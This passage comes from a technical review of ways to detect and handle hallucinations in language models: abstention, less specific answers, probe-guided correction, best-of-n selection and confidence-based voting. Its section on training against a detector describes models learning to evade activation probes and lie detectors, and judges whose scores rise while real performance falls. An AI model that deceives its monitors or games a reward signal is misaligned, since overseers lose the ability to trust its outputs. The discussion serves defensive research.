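A trigger based on doubt can't help when the model is sure of a false answer. The TriviaQA figures put a lower limit on how often this happens. Llama 3.1 8B was wrong on 36.4% of questions when it answered from memory, but the entropy trigger started a search on only 22%. Even if every search was for a question the model would have got wrong, at least 14% of all questions had a wrong answer and no search, which is about two in five of the model's errors.

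Internal signals miss some of these cases too. Liu and colleagues tested CtrlA's confidence score on 50 questions that the model couldn't answer and 50 that it could. The score failed to indicate low confidence on 8 of the questions the model couldn't answer and wrongly indicated it on 3 of those it could. SeaKR's signal, like semantic entropy, will probably miss false facts that the model has learned.

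### Searches that find nothing useful

On MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.0% with one search, slightly below its score from memory. No search trigger can raise that score much if the retrieved documents don't contain the answer.

Searching a poor source may raise cost more than it lowers accuracy. When Xie and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with a noisy collection of web pages, average accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 71.4% to 70.1%, but each correct response cost 3.6 times as much because the models kept searching. An operator who tracks only accuracy could miss the added cost.

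For an unanswerable question, the ideal search result is a page explaining that nobody knows or that the premise is false. The models correctly withheld an answer 89% to 99% of the time when all the retrieved documents were of this kind, but only 16% to 20% of the time when all of them seemed to support some answer. Pages that say something is unknown are rare, and made up only 13% to 22% of what the models retrieved for these questions.

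Running the detector again after a search may not reveal that the search failed because, as Magata and Shimomura found, the score can depend mostly on the answer's wording. Whichever check the system uses, it must be allowed to give no answer if the documents don't settle the question. Xie and colleagues tested three prompts that encouraged this, including one that had the model first judge whether the question was answerable. The prompts raised the share of unanswerable questions handled correctly from 50% to 60–63% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by less than 2 points.

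## Abstaining or giving a less specific answer

When a search finds nothing useful, or there is no time to run one, the system can withhold its doubtful answer and say that it doesn't know. It can also give a less specific answer, such as the decade of a person's birth instead of the exact date.

### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose a detector sorts a system's answers to 100 questions from least to most doubtful, and the five successive groups of 20 contain 1, 3, 6, 9 and 15 wrong answers. The system can give all of them or withhold the most doubtful groups:

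| Coverage | Right answers | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66 | 34 | 34% |
| 80% | 61 | 19 | 24% |
| 60% | 50 | 10 | 17% |
| 40% | 36 | 4 | 10% |
| 20% | 19 | 1 | 5% |

Withholding the 20 most doubtful of 100 answers removes 15 wrong ones and 5 right ones. Going from 40% to 20% coverage removes 3 wrong answers and 17 right ones. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarises the whole trade-off, and lower is better.

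An evaluation that reports only coverage and risk still allows a reader to work out how many right answers the system lost. If a system gets a share A of all questions right when it never abstains, then abstaining to a coverage c with a selective risk r loses

A − c(1 − r)

At 60% coverage in the table, this is 0.66 − 0.60 × 0.83, or about 16 right answers in every 100 questions.

Low coverage doesn't guarantee low risk. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 142 factual questions, first in full and then with the subject missing. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Coverage fell from 98% to 66% because the models often asked what the question meant. Selective risk still rose from 39% to 52% because the models guessed when they didn't ask.

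### Letting a detector decide whether to answer

Obeso and colleagues used a LoRA probe, trained with a penalty for changing the model's next-token probabilities, to withhold doubtful answers to short factual questions. Stricter thresholds lowered the error rate among the answers still given for every model tested, but a meaningful reduction meant withholding about half of the correct answers too. Llama-3.3-70B answered at most about 24 of every 100 questions correctly before any were withheld, so this would leave about 12 or fewer correct answers.

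A developer can also train the model itself to abstain, which usually requires labels showing which of its answers are wrong. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, tested whether the model's own token probabilities could replace those labels. They averaged the log-probabilities of the tokens in each answer, then trained the model to reply "I'm not sure" to the questions with the lowest averages and to repeat its own answer to the others. For comparison, they trained a second version to abstain wherever the labels marked its answer as wrong.

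On 700 short factual questions, the label-free and labelled versions showed no statistically detectable difference in error rate for any of six small models. This doesn't prove that the methods are equally good, because a low error rate is easier to reach when a model answers fewer questions. The label-free versions of two Qwen models answered fewer than 10% of the questions, while every labelled version answered about 15% or more.

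The last column below applies the formula for lost answers to the label-free versions, assuming that the untrained models answered every question.

| Model | Error rate before | Coverage after | Selective risk after | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 19% | 38.5% | 60% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 28% | 17.1% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.5% | 38% | 16.4% | 43% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 75.9% | 8% | 28.6% | 76% |
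| Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 9% | 18.5% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.9% | 19% | 17.9% | 63% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, abstention prevented about 38 wrong answers per 100 questions but also withheld about 24 right ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 0.6 times as much harm as losing a right one. This threshold is low because the model was wrong so often.

After a search, the system also has to check whether the documents contain the answer. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026) built a detector for this in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*. They took a model's average activations for questions that couldn't be answered from the accompanying passage and subtracted the average for questions that could. This gave one candidate direction for each layer and token position. They added each candidate to the model's activations and kept the one that most increased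 the probability of the reply "unanswerable". The detector scores a new question by taking the dot product of the model's activations with that direction.

Across four datasets and two models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, this method had an average F1 of 82% to 84% when the direction came from the dataset it was tested on. A logistic regression did slightly better, at 87% to 88%. On other datasets, the share of unanswerable questions that the logistic regression caught fell by 30 percentage points, while the share that the direction caught fell by 7.

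Most of the direction's remaining failures came from the threshold. With Llama-3, a direction and threshold from the MuSiQue dataset caught 18.5% of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. Resetting the threshold using SQuAD examples raised this to 78.1% without changing the direction. The method was weaker on questions with false premises, where F1 was about 60% even with a new threshold.

The direction works better as a score, with the system abstaining only when the score is above a threshold, than as a vector added to the activations for every question. When it was added at the highest strength tested, the models declined 96.8% of the unanswerable questions but also 95.2% of the answerable ones.

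Documents that contradict each other may need a different check. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested a gate that blocked answers if they varied between samples or had little overlap with the supplied text. On ten questions with conflicting sources, the gate let through seven unjustified answers from GPT-4o, which had picked one source and repeated it consistently. Instructing the model to abstain when the evidence was insufficient prevented unjustified answers to all ten questions, but it also made the model decline one of ten answerable questions. The test was very small and the model is old, but semantic entropy also misses unjustified answers that a model repeats consistently.

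### Why models answer when they carry a signal of ignorance

Lavi and colleagues found that detectors reading two models' activations identified more unanswerable questions than the models did in their replies. When prompted to reply "unanswerable" where appropriate, the models did so for 57% and 65% of the unanswerable SQuAD questions. Detectors using directions taken from the models' activations caught 80% and 82%. They also had higher F1 scores, so they weren't just flagging more questions.

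A probe can identify unanswerable questions that the model still answers, because the probe only needs information that separates them from answerable ones. The model's later layers may use that information weakly or not at all. Even near-perfect probe accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the model will abstain.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a language model that determine whether it answers or abstains. The model's layers contain attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP sublayers, which process each token separately. These components add their outputs to a running total, and the final total determines the scores of the possible next tokens. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "I don't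 know". The model tends to answer when this margin is positive, and the margin's sign matched whether the full response was an answer or an abstention 97.6% of the time.

The components' outputs add up, so their contributions to the margin do too. If the earlier components contribute +6 and the later ones −4, the margin is +2 and the model answers, even though the later components pushed toward abstaining.

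To find the components that promote answering or abstention, the team gave each component an adjustable gate that could reduce its output. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while pushing every gate open in one run and closed in another. Components promoted answering if their gates stayed open despite the pressure to close, and abstention if their gates stayed closed despite the pressure to open. In ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the two groups together made up a median of 5.2% of components.

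The components that promoted answering were generally in earlier layers. The margin in favor of answering rose through about the first 80% of the layers, even for questions the model eventually declined, and the push toward abstention often came too late to reverse it. Amplifying the answering components eliminated nearly all mistaken abstentions, but the model still answered many unanswerable questions even with the abstaining components amplified a thousandfold.

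But late correction can't be the whole explanation. Removing the answering components also made the models answer more often, which wouldn't happen if the two groups simply had opposite effects. The models also answered 30% of the unanswerable questions and declined 32% of the answerable ones.

Still, a small neural network that used these components' contributions raised the share of correct decisions from 69% to 81%. Mistaken abstentions fell from 32% to 13%. Unsupported answers fell much less, from about 30% to 25%, as inferred from the accuracy figures. A logistic regression on the same inputs achieved most of the gain. These results concern questions that lack an available answer, and Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, such as a false birth year for a well-documented person.

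### How scoring rules reward guessing

Training and evaluation may also teach models to answer when they should abstain. Sadi and colleagues cite Kalai and colleagues (2026), who argue that scoring models only on accuracy encourages hallucination because a guess may earn a point and abstaining never does.

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −k and an abstention scores 0. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

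p − k(1 − p)

which is above zero when p > k/(k + 1). *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) sets k to 4, so answering pays only when the chance of being right is above 80%. Ordinary accuracy sets k to 0, and then a guess never has a lower expected score than an abstention. The earlier losses of 10 for passing a false claim and 6 for deleting a true one correspond to a k of 10/6, which gives the same threshold as before.

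The choice of k can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions and gets 60 right, while another answers 70 and gets 55 right. The first is ahead on accuracy, 60 to 55. With k at 1, the second is ahead, 40 to 20. The second leads whenever k is above 0.2, meaning that the penalty for a wrong answer is more than a fifth of the credit for a right one.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that four prominent benchmarks, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, give no credit for abstaining. The incentive to guess is strongest in multiple-choice tests, where a random choice among four options scores a quarter of a point on average. A random guess at an open question scores almost nothing, so guessing helps only if the model has some idea of the answer. Graded scoring doesn't necessarily remove the problem. WildBench rates answers to real user requests on a ten-point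 scale, but according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), its rubric suggests that "I don't know" would score lower than a fair answer with minor hallucinations.

A penalty for wrong answers is the most direct remedy, but someone has to choose its size, k, and users differ. With k at 4, abstaining scores higher on average than giving an answer with a 25% chance of error, which may suit a company's support desk but not someone brainstorming. Publishing risk at several levels of coverage avoids imposing one choice on everyone. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) similarly argues that lower coverage should not count as a failure unless the evaluation also reports the risk.

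Developers can also change the rewards during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models some reward for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

### Hedging or marking a doubtful claim

Hedging keeps the claim and adds a warning, such as "probably born in 1931". Models' unprompted hedges poorly predict their errors. In Sadi and colleagues' tests, 75% of wrong answers had no hedge, and hedges separated wrong answers from right ones barely better than chance (AUROC 0.56). Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%. When the question lacked its subject, only 6% of the attempted answers stated an assumption or mentioned what was missing.

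A system can instead add the warning wherever a detector flags a claim. It can do this by highlighting doubtful words, as Obeso and colleagues do in an example of legal text. Words with higher probe scores get stronger shading, and those scoring below 0.4 get none. The reader loses no content and can see which names and dates to check.

Marking leaves the checking to the reader, and it still produces false flags. In the earlier batch of 1,000 names and dates, 90 of the 160 flagged ones were true. Readers who check several marked dates and find them correct may start to ignore the marks. The system would also leave 30 false details unmarked, and readers might trust those more because other details carry warnings.

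A general hedge can also be unclear about what is in doubt. "Probably 10 March 1879" could mean that the day, the month, or even the year is uncertain. "Born in 1879" drops the doubtful part and keeps the rest.

### From an exact date to a decade

People often give a less specific answer when they are unsure. Someone who doesn't know which town a cyclist comes from may still know that the cyclist is Australian. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, tested whether language models do the same. They gave Pythia models unfinished sentences such as "Allan Peiper was born in", and replaced some of the real names with invented ones that rarely or never appeared in the training data.

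A probe on the activations at the end of the name distinguished real names from invented ones, with an AUROC above 0.9 for most of the larger models. A second probe, read just before the completion, predicted whether the model would write something specific or general. But the models overwhelmingly wrote specific places for invented people too. When the team compared the probabilities of ready-made completions, the larger models also assigned a higher probability to a wrong specific place than to a correct general phrase such as "his hometown".

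These results may not hold for current assistants. Pythia models have only learned to continue text, and in ordinary writing a place name usually follows "was born in". The preference for specific places could therefore partly reflect writing style. The experiment does show that a model can carry both signals without connecting them.

A system can use the model's confidence to make an answer less specific after the model has written it. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, split a long answer into claims and ask the model for its confidence in each one. If its confidence in a claim is below a threshold, the model writes a series of less specific versions and rates those too. The system keeps the most specific version that meets the threshold, or drops the claim if none does, and then has the model rewrite the text.

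To measure how much content survives, Goren and colleagues count how many people in the database Wikidata fit a claim. If n of N people fit, the claim's information is

1 − log n / log N

"Born in London" fits about 20,000 of 12.4 million people and scores 0.39 for information. "Born in England" fits about 135,000 and scores 0.28. Replacing London with England keeps about 70% of the information, whereas deleting the claim keeps none.

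Across five models, making claims less specific gave a better trade-off between risk and coverage than deleting them. With coverage measured as the share of information kept, AURC was lower by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on questions about other subjects. The method requires several extra generations per answer and relies on the model's stated confidence. A probe could supply the confidence instead, but it would have to score the less specific versions as well as the original claim.

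In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) trained models to choose an answer's level of detail in a single pass. They sampled 20 answers to each question about a person's dates and places and found the most specific value that at least 16 of them shared. If the samples gave different days but mostly the same year, the model learned to answer with the year. If they had too little in common, it learned to say it didn't know.

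Their score for dates gives −1 for a wrong answer, 0 for an abstention, and between 0 and 1 for a right answer, depending on how far it narrows down a 1,000-year range:

log(1,000 years / remaining interval) / log(1,000 years / 1 day)

An exact date is worth 1, a year 0.54, a decade 0.36 and a century 0.18. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of knowing someone's birth year, with these chances at the other levels:

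| Answer | Value if right | Chance of being right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact date | 1.00 | 45% | −0.10 |
| Year | 0.54 | 60% | −0.08 |
| Decade | 0.36 | 90% | 0.22 |
| Century | 0.18 | 99% | 0.17 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | n/a | 0 |

The decade is the best answer here. A system that could only give the year or abstain would abstain, and the reader would learn nothing about the date.

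Ellinger and Groh compared their training with an instruction to be less specific when unsure, and with a simple rule that cut every date to the same level. These are the average scores for dates:

| Model | Unchanged | Instruction | Same level for every date | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −0.74 | −0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −0.24 | −0.20 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
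| Gemma 4 31B | −0.03 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

The instruction did little for the three smaller models. The simple rule did much better, although its figures are slightly inflated because Ellinger and Groh chose the level using the test results. An operator could apply a version of this rule without training by having the system shorten a flagged date to its year.

Training was the best option for two models but not for Gemma, the largest. On other kinds of question, it often led Gemma to give a wrong answer where it had previously abstained. One possible reason is that requiring 16 of 20 samples to agree was too loose. Training also teaches a model that consistently gives the wrong year to keep giving it.

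Less specific answers can also make accuracy misleading. Shortening LFM2.5's dates to just the century raised its accuracy from 14% to 87%, but its average score was only 0.03, barely better than saying "I don't know" every time.

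## Correcting, retracting and resampling

A system loses information when it withholds a doubtful claim or makes it less specific. It can instead ask the model to correct the claim, or sample several answers and keep the one a detector scores best. Without a search, the better answer has to come from the model itself.

### How the model repairs a flagged claim

Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire built a repair system around Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. The first of its four probes finds claims, such as names, dates, citations and other checkable details, by predicting whether each token belongs to the same claim as the token before it. A second probe estimates the chance that each claim is false and flags the claim if that chance is 0.7 or higher.

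The system then opens a separate context and tells the model that a grader has questioned this claim in a student's text. The model should maintain the claim if it is confident, retract it if it is unsure, and correct it only if it can give a specific replacement. It writes a short passage to match its choice. The system inserts a retraction or correction into the answer directly after the claim, and the model continues writing from there. The reader sees the original claim, then a phrase such as "actually, let me check that", then the repair.

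Two more probes score the repairs. One estimates the chance that a correction fixed the error without adding a new one, and the other estimates the chance that a retraction withdrew the right thing. These scores serve as rewards during training and later help choose among several sampled repairs.

To train the probes, Prasad and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro check about 5 million of Gemma's claims with web search and grade about 660,000 repairs. Untrained Gemma was bad at repairing false claims. It maintained 39% of them, tried to correct 48% and retracted 13%. Only 15% of the graded corrections worked, compared with 69% of the retractions. The model can retract a birth year just by identifying what is in doubt, but it has to know the right year to correct it.

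Reinforcement learning then made highly scored repairs more likely. After 60 steps, the model was correcting fewer than 3% of the false claims that the probe caught and properly retracting about half, because retraction is the easier way to earn a reward. Prasad and colleagues had anticipated this, so they capped the reward for retractions at about two thirds of the reward for corrections and added an adjustable penalty that pushed the mix towards 60% corrections and 40% retractions. By step 360, with one repair sampled per flag, the model corrected 17% of the false claims that the probe caught and properly retracted 36%.

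### Where the 58% reduction comes from

On 999 held-out prompts, the full system reduced false claims by 58%. It sampled 32 repairs for each flag and used the best. Averages from the published results show how the total builds up:

| Stage | False claims per answer | Share of the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, no repairs | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, no repairs | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model, with repairs in the text as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
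| After counting what the repairs themselves fixed and damaged | 7.4 | 13 points |

The largest part of the drop in false claims comes from errors that the model never makes. Once a correction is in the text, the model doesn't build on the false claim, and it may also become more careful in general. It makes somewhat fewer claims, about 59 per answer instead of 64, but this explains little of the drop, because the share of claims that are false also falls, from 28% to 16%.

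The repairs themselves contribute less. The second probe caught 56% of the remaining false claims. Of the claims it caught, the model fixed 22% and properly retracted 36%, and the other 42% stayed wrong in some way. In one answer, Gemma invented the people behind *Eisner v. Macomber*, a real US Supreme Court case about taxing stock dividends. When the probe flagged the invented details, Gemma retracted its claim that the case existed.

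Without retraining, Gemma gets a 31% reduction from the same monitoring, with one repair sampled per flag. A developer who trains the probes but never retrains the model can therefore get more than half of the headline result. Prasad and colleagues attribute about 25 of the 31 points to having the repairs in the text. Sampling 32 repairs adds little once the model is retrained, since the published reduction with a single repair is about 57%.

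Repairs in the text can also derail an answer, which happened about 3% of the time. In one answer, the model correctly fixed a detail about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, then wrongly wrote that it had never heard of the case. For the rest of the answer, it discussed the case and retracted what it had just written.

Gemini labelled the training data and also graded the final results, so some of the measured improvement could come from reproducing Gemini's mistakes. The team checked more than 500 labels by hand. Other side effects were small. The largest drop across ten standard benchmarks was two points, on MMLU.

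### True claims changed by mistake

The "maintain" option should make a false flag nearly harmless, because the model can recheck a correct birth year and keep it.

In practice, training nearly eliminated this protection. About 15% of flags, or roughly one per answer, fell on claims that weren't false. With one repair sampled per flag, untrained Gemma left 29% to 44% of these claims unchanged, depending on the run, while the trained model changed almost all of them. The 58% figure already counts each of these changes as a new false claim, and the system still repaired about 3.4 false claims for every true one it changed. The evaluation counted any correction or retraction of a true claim as damage without judging the new text, so some of the changes may have been harmless rewordings.

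The rewards probably explain most of this. The model earned nothing for maintaining a claim and at least a small reward for any readable, specific change. The two grading probes were also trained only on repairs to false claims, so their training data had no examples of a true claim being spoiled. A developer could add true claims to the training data and reward the model for maintaining them. An operator who can't retrain the model could apply a repair only when search results contradict the original claim.

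### What the probes save

Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing rewards with probes cost $3,818 over the first 300 training steps. Using Gemini with web search for the same number of judgments would have cost at least $344,064 in search fees, about 90 times as much. Neither figure includes the cost of the labels needed to train the probes, so the saving is smaller for a developer who trains only one model.

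The team also fine-tuned Gemma directly on the labelled repairs, which takes less compute than reinforcement learning but did worse. It reduced hallucinations by 39% with repairs in the text, but the fine-tuned model made as many false claims of its own as before. An earlier version of the project used Gemma's written ratings as the reward instead of the probes, and the model came to hallucinate more.

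### Training a model against a detector

If a model is rewarded for a good score on a probe that reads its own activations, it could learn to fool the probe by changing those activations while still writing the same false claims. Prasad and colleagues therefore ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy processed each repair and produced its own activations, so the model in training could change its score only by changing the text. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) also freezes its internal detector, to keep the detector's calibration from shifting while the agents learn.

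The results show no sign of evasion over 360 training steps. More repairs succeeded as training went on, as graded by Gemini, which was not part of the reward. The second probe caught 61% of false claims in the trained model's answers and 62% in the untrained model's. Repairs selected with the grading probes were equally good whether the probes were run on the trained model or the frozen copy.

But a frozen copy doesn't stop a model from learning to write text that scores well for the wrong reasons. Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested this risk in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They trained a lie detector on a model's activations and used it only to label example responses for later training. Undetected lies scored highest, at 2, while true responses scored 1 and detected lies scored −1.

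The outcome depended on the detector's recall, the share of lies it caught. Above about 90%, reinforcement learning generally produced honest models. Below about 75%, the trained models lied in over 85% of responses, and the detector used in training missed nearly all of those lies. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model reduced lying, even at a recall of around 70%. Training on a fixed set of responses also reduced lying, keeping it below 25% at realistic levels of recall, because the model couldn't try out new lies and see which ones worked.

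Prasad and colleagues gave no extra reward for being wrong, which probably reduced the incentive to evade, and they penalised drift and unreadable text. They acknowledge that longer training might change the result. Even when training doesn't reward deception, a weak judge can let real performance decline. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write code, using a language model as the judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the judge's scores rose while performance on real tests peaked early and then declined. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the final score on real tests was 0.869, close to the 0.884 from training on the tests themselves. There was only one run with each judge.

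These results are a reason to keep at least one detector out of training, so that it can show whether the model has adapted to the others.

### Why a flag doesn't provide the right answer

*Detection Without Correction* tested whether shifting a model's activations along a direction that separates false answers from true ones can correct its errors. The test used 500 trivia questions and seven models of 117 million to 7 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers took the difference between the average activations for wrong and right answers and added it to the activations just before the answer began, at six strengths, three in each direction. None of the 42 combinations of model and strength turned a wrong answer into a right one.

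The experiment covers only a narrow kind of steering, at one layer and one token position. The probes were also weak, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73, so their directions may have been poor choices for steering. Stronger interventions on larger models might correct some errors.

A more basic obstacle is that a high probe score for "born in 1931" doesn't show whether the right year is 1932 or 1913. Lavi and colleagues found that steering can make a model more cautious, but that doesn't provide the right year either.

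A model can therefore correct itself only if it has the right fact and can produce it. *Inside-Out* (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of a set of factual questions. For 64% of the questions, on average, the right answer never appeared, so even a perfect detector couldn't have selected it. For those questions, the system has to search, use a more knowledgeable model or abstain.

The system also has to recognise a good repair, and the detector that found the error may be the wrong tool for this. *PAIR* (Kim, In and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had made a mistake earlier in a task, and compared steps that continued the mistake with steps that fixed it. Three probes on the model's hidden states (its activations at each layer) did no better than chance at telling these apart, and tended to rate the continued mistake as more likely to be correct. The probes had been trained on error-free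 contexts, where a step that fits what came before is usually right, but after a mistake the correct step contradicts it.

Using such a probe as a reward would train an agent to stick to its errors. A probe based on attention patterns, which reflect how the model weights different parts of the text, did much better than chance on the same test. Hidden-state probes were still better when the context contained no mistakes, so Kim and colleagues combined the two types of signal. Prasad and colleagues instead avoided the problem by training separate probes on labelled repairs.

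### Keeping the best of several answers

In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the best score. Prasad and colleagues tested this with repairs from untrained Gemma. The system first took a majority vote on which action to use, then kept the highest-scoring repair of that type. For comparison, they also had Gemma rate the repairs itself from 1 to 10.

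| Repairs sampled per flag | False claims repaired, chosen by probe | False claims repaired, chosen by Gemma's ratings | True claims left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 37% |
| 8 | 26% | 21% | 9% |
| 32 | 31% | 22% | 3% |
| 256 | 34% | 22% | 0.5% |

The probe doubled the share of caught false claims that the model repaired, while Gemma's own ratings helped much less. But even with 256 samples, the untrained model repaired a smaller share than the 52% that the trained model repaired with one sample in the same setting.

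The last column shows that taking a majority vote over more samples removed the protection for true claims, even without training. A single sample often maintains a true claim, but "maintain" almost never wins a majority among many samples. An operator could prevent this by choosing "maintain" whenever it appears in a set share of samples, but this would leave more false claims in place.

### How hard selection favours answers that fool the detector

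Suppose a model gives the right birth year in 20% of its samples. The detector catches 70% of wrong years and wrongly flags 10% of right ones. Out of 100 samples, 18 right years and 24 wrong ones go unflagged. If the system keeps sampling until it gets an unflagged answer, that answer is right 18 times out of 42, or 43% of the time. In general, the accuracy is

p(1 − f) / (p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − r))

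where p is the share of samples that are right, f is the false positive rate and r is the recall.

This is a large improvement on 20%, and four samples are enough to get most of it. They raise accuracy to about 38%, even if the system returns a flagged answer when all four are flagged. No number of samples raises it above 43%, because the system can't tell the 24 wrong years the detector missed from the 18 right ones. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) derives this ceiling for best-of-n selection in general. If the detector missed no wrong answers, false flags would only make the system draw more samples.

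The ceiling is much lower on hard questions. If the model is right in only 1% of samples, an answer that the same detector doesn't flag is right about 3% of the time. A long run of flagged answers before one passes is therefore a sign that the passing answer may be wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports that in mathematical reasoning, answers that passed a checker were wrong more often when the model had needed more attempts to pass.

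With a graded score, more sampling can make the result worse. Best-of-n selection depends mostly on the very highest scores, where a detector's errors may be unlike its errors elsewhere. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the expected accuracy with n samples as

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du

Here u is an answer's rank by score, from 0 to 1, so an answer at u = 0.99 scores higher than 99% of the model's answers to that question. Q(u) is the chance that an answer at that rank is right. As n grows, the weight n·u^(n−1) concentrates near u = 1. With 64 samples, about half of the weight lies in the top 1% of scores.

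Take a detector that gives answers in the lower half a 30% chance of being right and answers in the upper half a 60% chance, except for the top 1%. Those are mostly wrong answers that happen to fool it, and only 20% are right. Putting these values into the formula gives

| Answers sampled | Chance that the selected answer is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 4 | 57% |
| 8 | 57% |
| 64 | 41% |
| 256 | 23% |

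This problem would barely show up in an ordinary accuracy test, because the detector's AUROC is 0.64 and would be only 0.65 if the top 1% were as reliable as the rest of the upper half.

Whether accuracy falls depends on how the score's errors are distributed. Gui and colleagues show that more samples keep helping if the errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated to the quality of the answer. If very large errors are common enough, they produce most of the top scores, and accuracy eventually returns to that of a randomly chosen answer. It can fall even lower if the score is noisiest for bad answers.

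On real data, Gui and colleagues found that such declines were rare. Among 65 combinations of tasks and reward models (models trained to score answers), the only failures were in code generation. These tests used only 32 answers per prompt, so they are weak evidence about much larger samples. In a separate test on 500 maths problems with 256 answers each, one reward model scored the answers without being given the question. Accuracy was highest with four samples and was six percentage points lower at 256. No reward model showed a clear decline when it was given the question.

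Prasad and colleagues saw no decline with up to 256 repairs either. The worked example is therefore a warning that accuracy can decline, and an operator can check for this by labelling many answers to a set of questions and plotting accuracy against n. Gui and colleagues recommend using half of the labelled data to choose a limit and the other half to test it. The operator shouldn't assume the results hold for more samples than the test included.

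### Voting and stopping weak attempts early

For problems with a short final answer, a system can combine many attempts by majority vote instead of trusting a single score. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, use the model's confidence to decide which attempts get a vote. Their method, DeepConf, works on reasoning traces, the long working-out that a model writes before its answer. It computes a confidence at each token from the k most likely options:

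C = −(1/k) Σ log P

C is high when one option is nearly certain, because the others then have tiny probabilities. With two options, C is 0.69 if the probabilities are 50% each and 2.3 if they are 99% and 1%.

Averaging confidence over a whole trace can hide a short stretch where the reasoning broke down. DeepConf therefore also averages confidence over sliding windows of about 2,000 tokens, and can score a trace by its least confident window, the least confident tenth of its windows, or its last 2,000 or so tokens. It keeps the most confident traces and weights each one's vote by its confidence.

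DeepConf can also use the lowest-window score to stop weak traces early. For each question, it first generates 16 complete traces and sets a threshold that only the most confident 10% would pass. It abandons any later trace as soon as a window scores below that threshold. Sampling ends when one answer has 95% of the weighted vote or the total reaches 512 traces. The results below are from maths competitions, with savings measured against an ordinary vote over 512 complete traces.

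| Model | Competition | Majority vote | DeepConf | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 92.5% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT 2025 | 69.8% | 77.6% | 64% |
| Qwen3-32B | BRUMO 2025 | 93.3% | 92.4% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 97.9% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 92.8% | 92.0% | 76% |

Part of the saving comes from ending the vote once the traces agree, which an operator could do without a confidence signal.

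Strict filtering hurts when a model is confident in a wrong answer. Suppose 300 of 512 traces reach the right answer, but 30 of the 51 most confident ones share the same wrong answer. The full vote is right, but the filtered vote is probably wrong. Fu and colleagues saw this kind of loss with GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT, where keeping only the 10% of traces with the most confident final stretch lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 88.9%. Keeping the top 90% left it unchanged. Confidence can also be a poor guide to reasoning quality. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) tested nine open models and found that choosing the most confident traces can improve or degrade it.

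Stopping at the first drop in confidence may cut off a model that is exploring an idea and about to recover. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026) therefore tracks confidence over the whole trace. Successful traces tended to reach high confidence early, while confidence in failing ones kept fluctuating. A system can then end a trace once its confidence is high, and give up on a trace only after its confidence has been unstable for some time.

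DeepConf saves computation only for systems that already generate many samples per question. An assistant that normally writes one answer would have to generate 16 complete traces before it could stop any early. Voting also requires answers that the system can match, such as numbers. To use voting on a biography, the system would have to compare the samples fact by fact.

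## Passing flagged cases to a stronger checker or a person

A different checker can sometimes catch a mistake that a model makes every time, which sampling and voting can't do. Escalation is especially useful for suspected misuse, because a web search or a fresh sample reveals little about whether a request is harmful.

### Why the first stage can be wrong often

When a detector escalates the cases it flags instead of refusing them, a false positive triggers one run of the second checker rather than denying a legitimate user an answer. McKenzie and colleagues made this point about activation probes, and Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* gives the same reason for the design of Claude's safeguards. The operator can therefore lower the detector's threshold until it catches nearly everything bad, and accept the many false positives that result.

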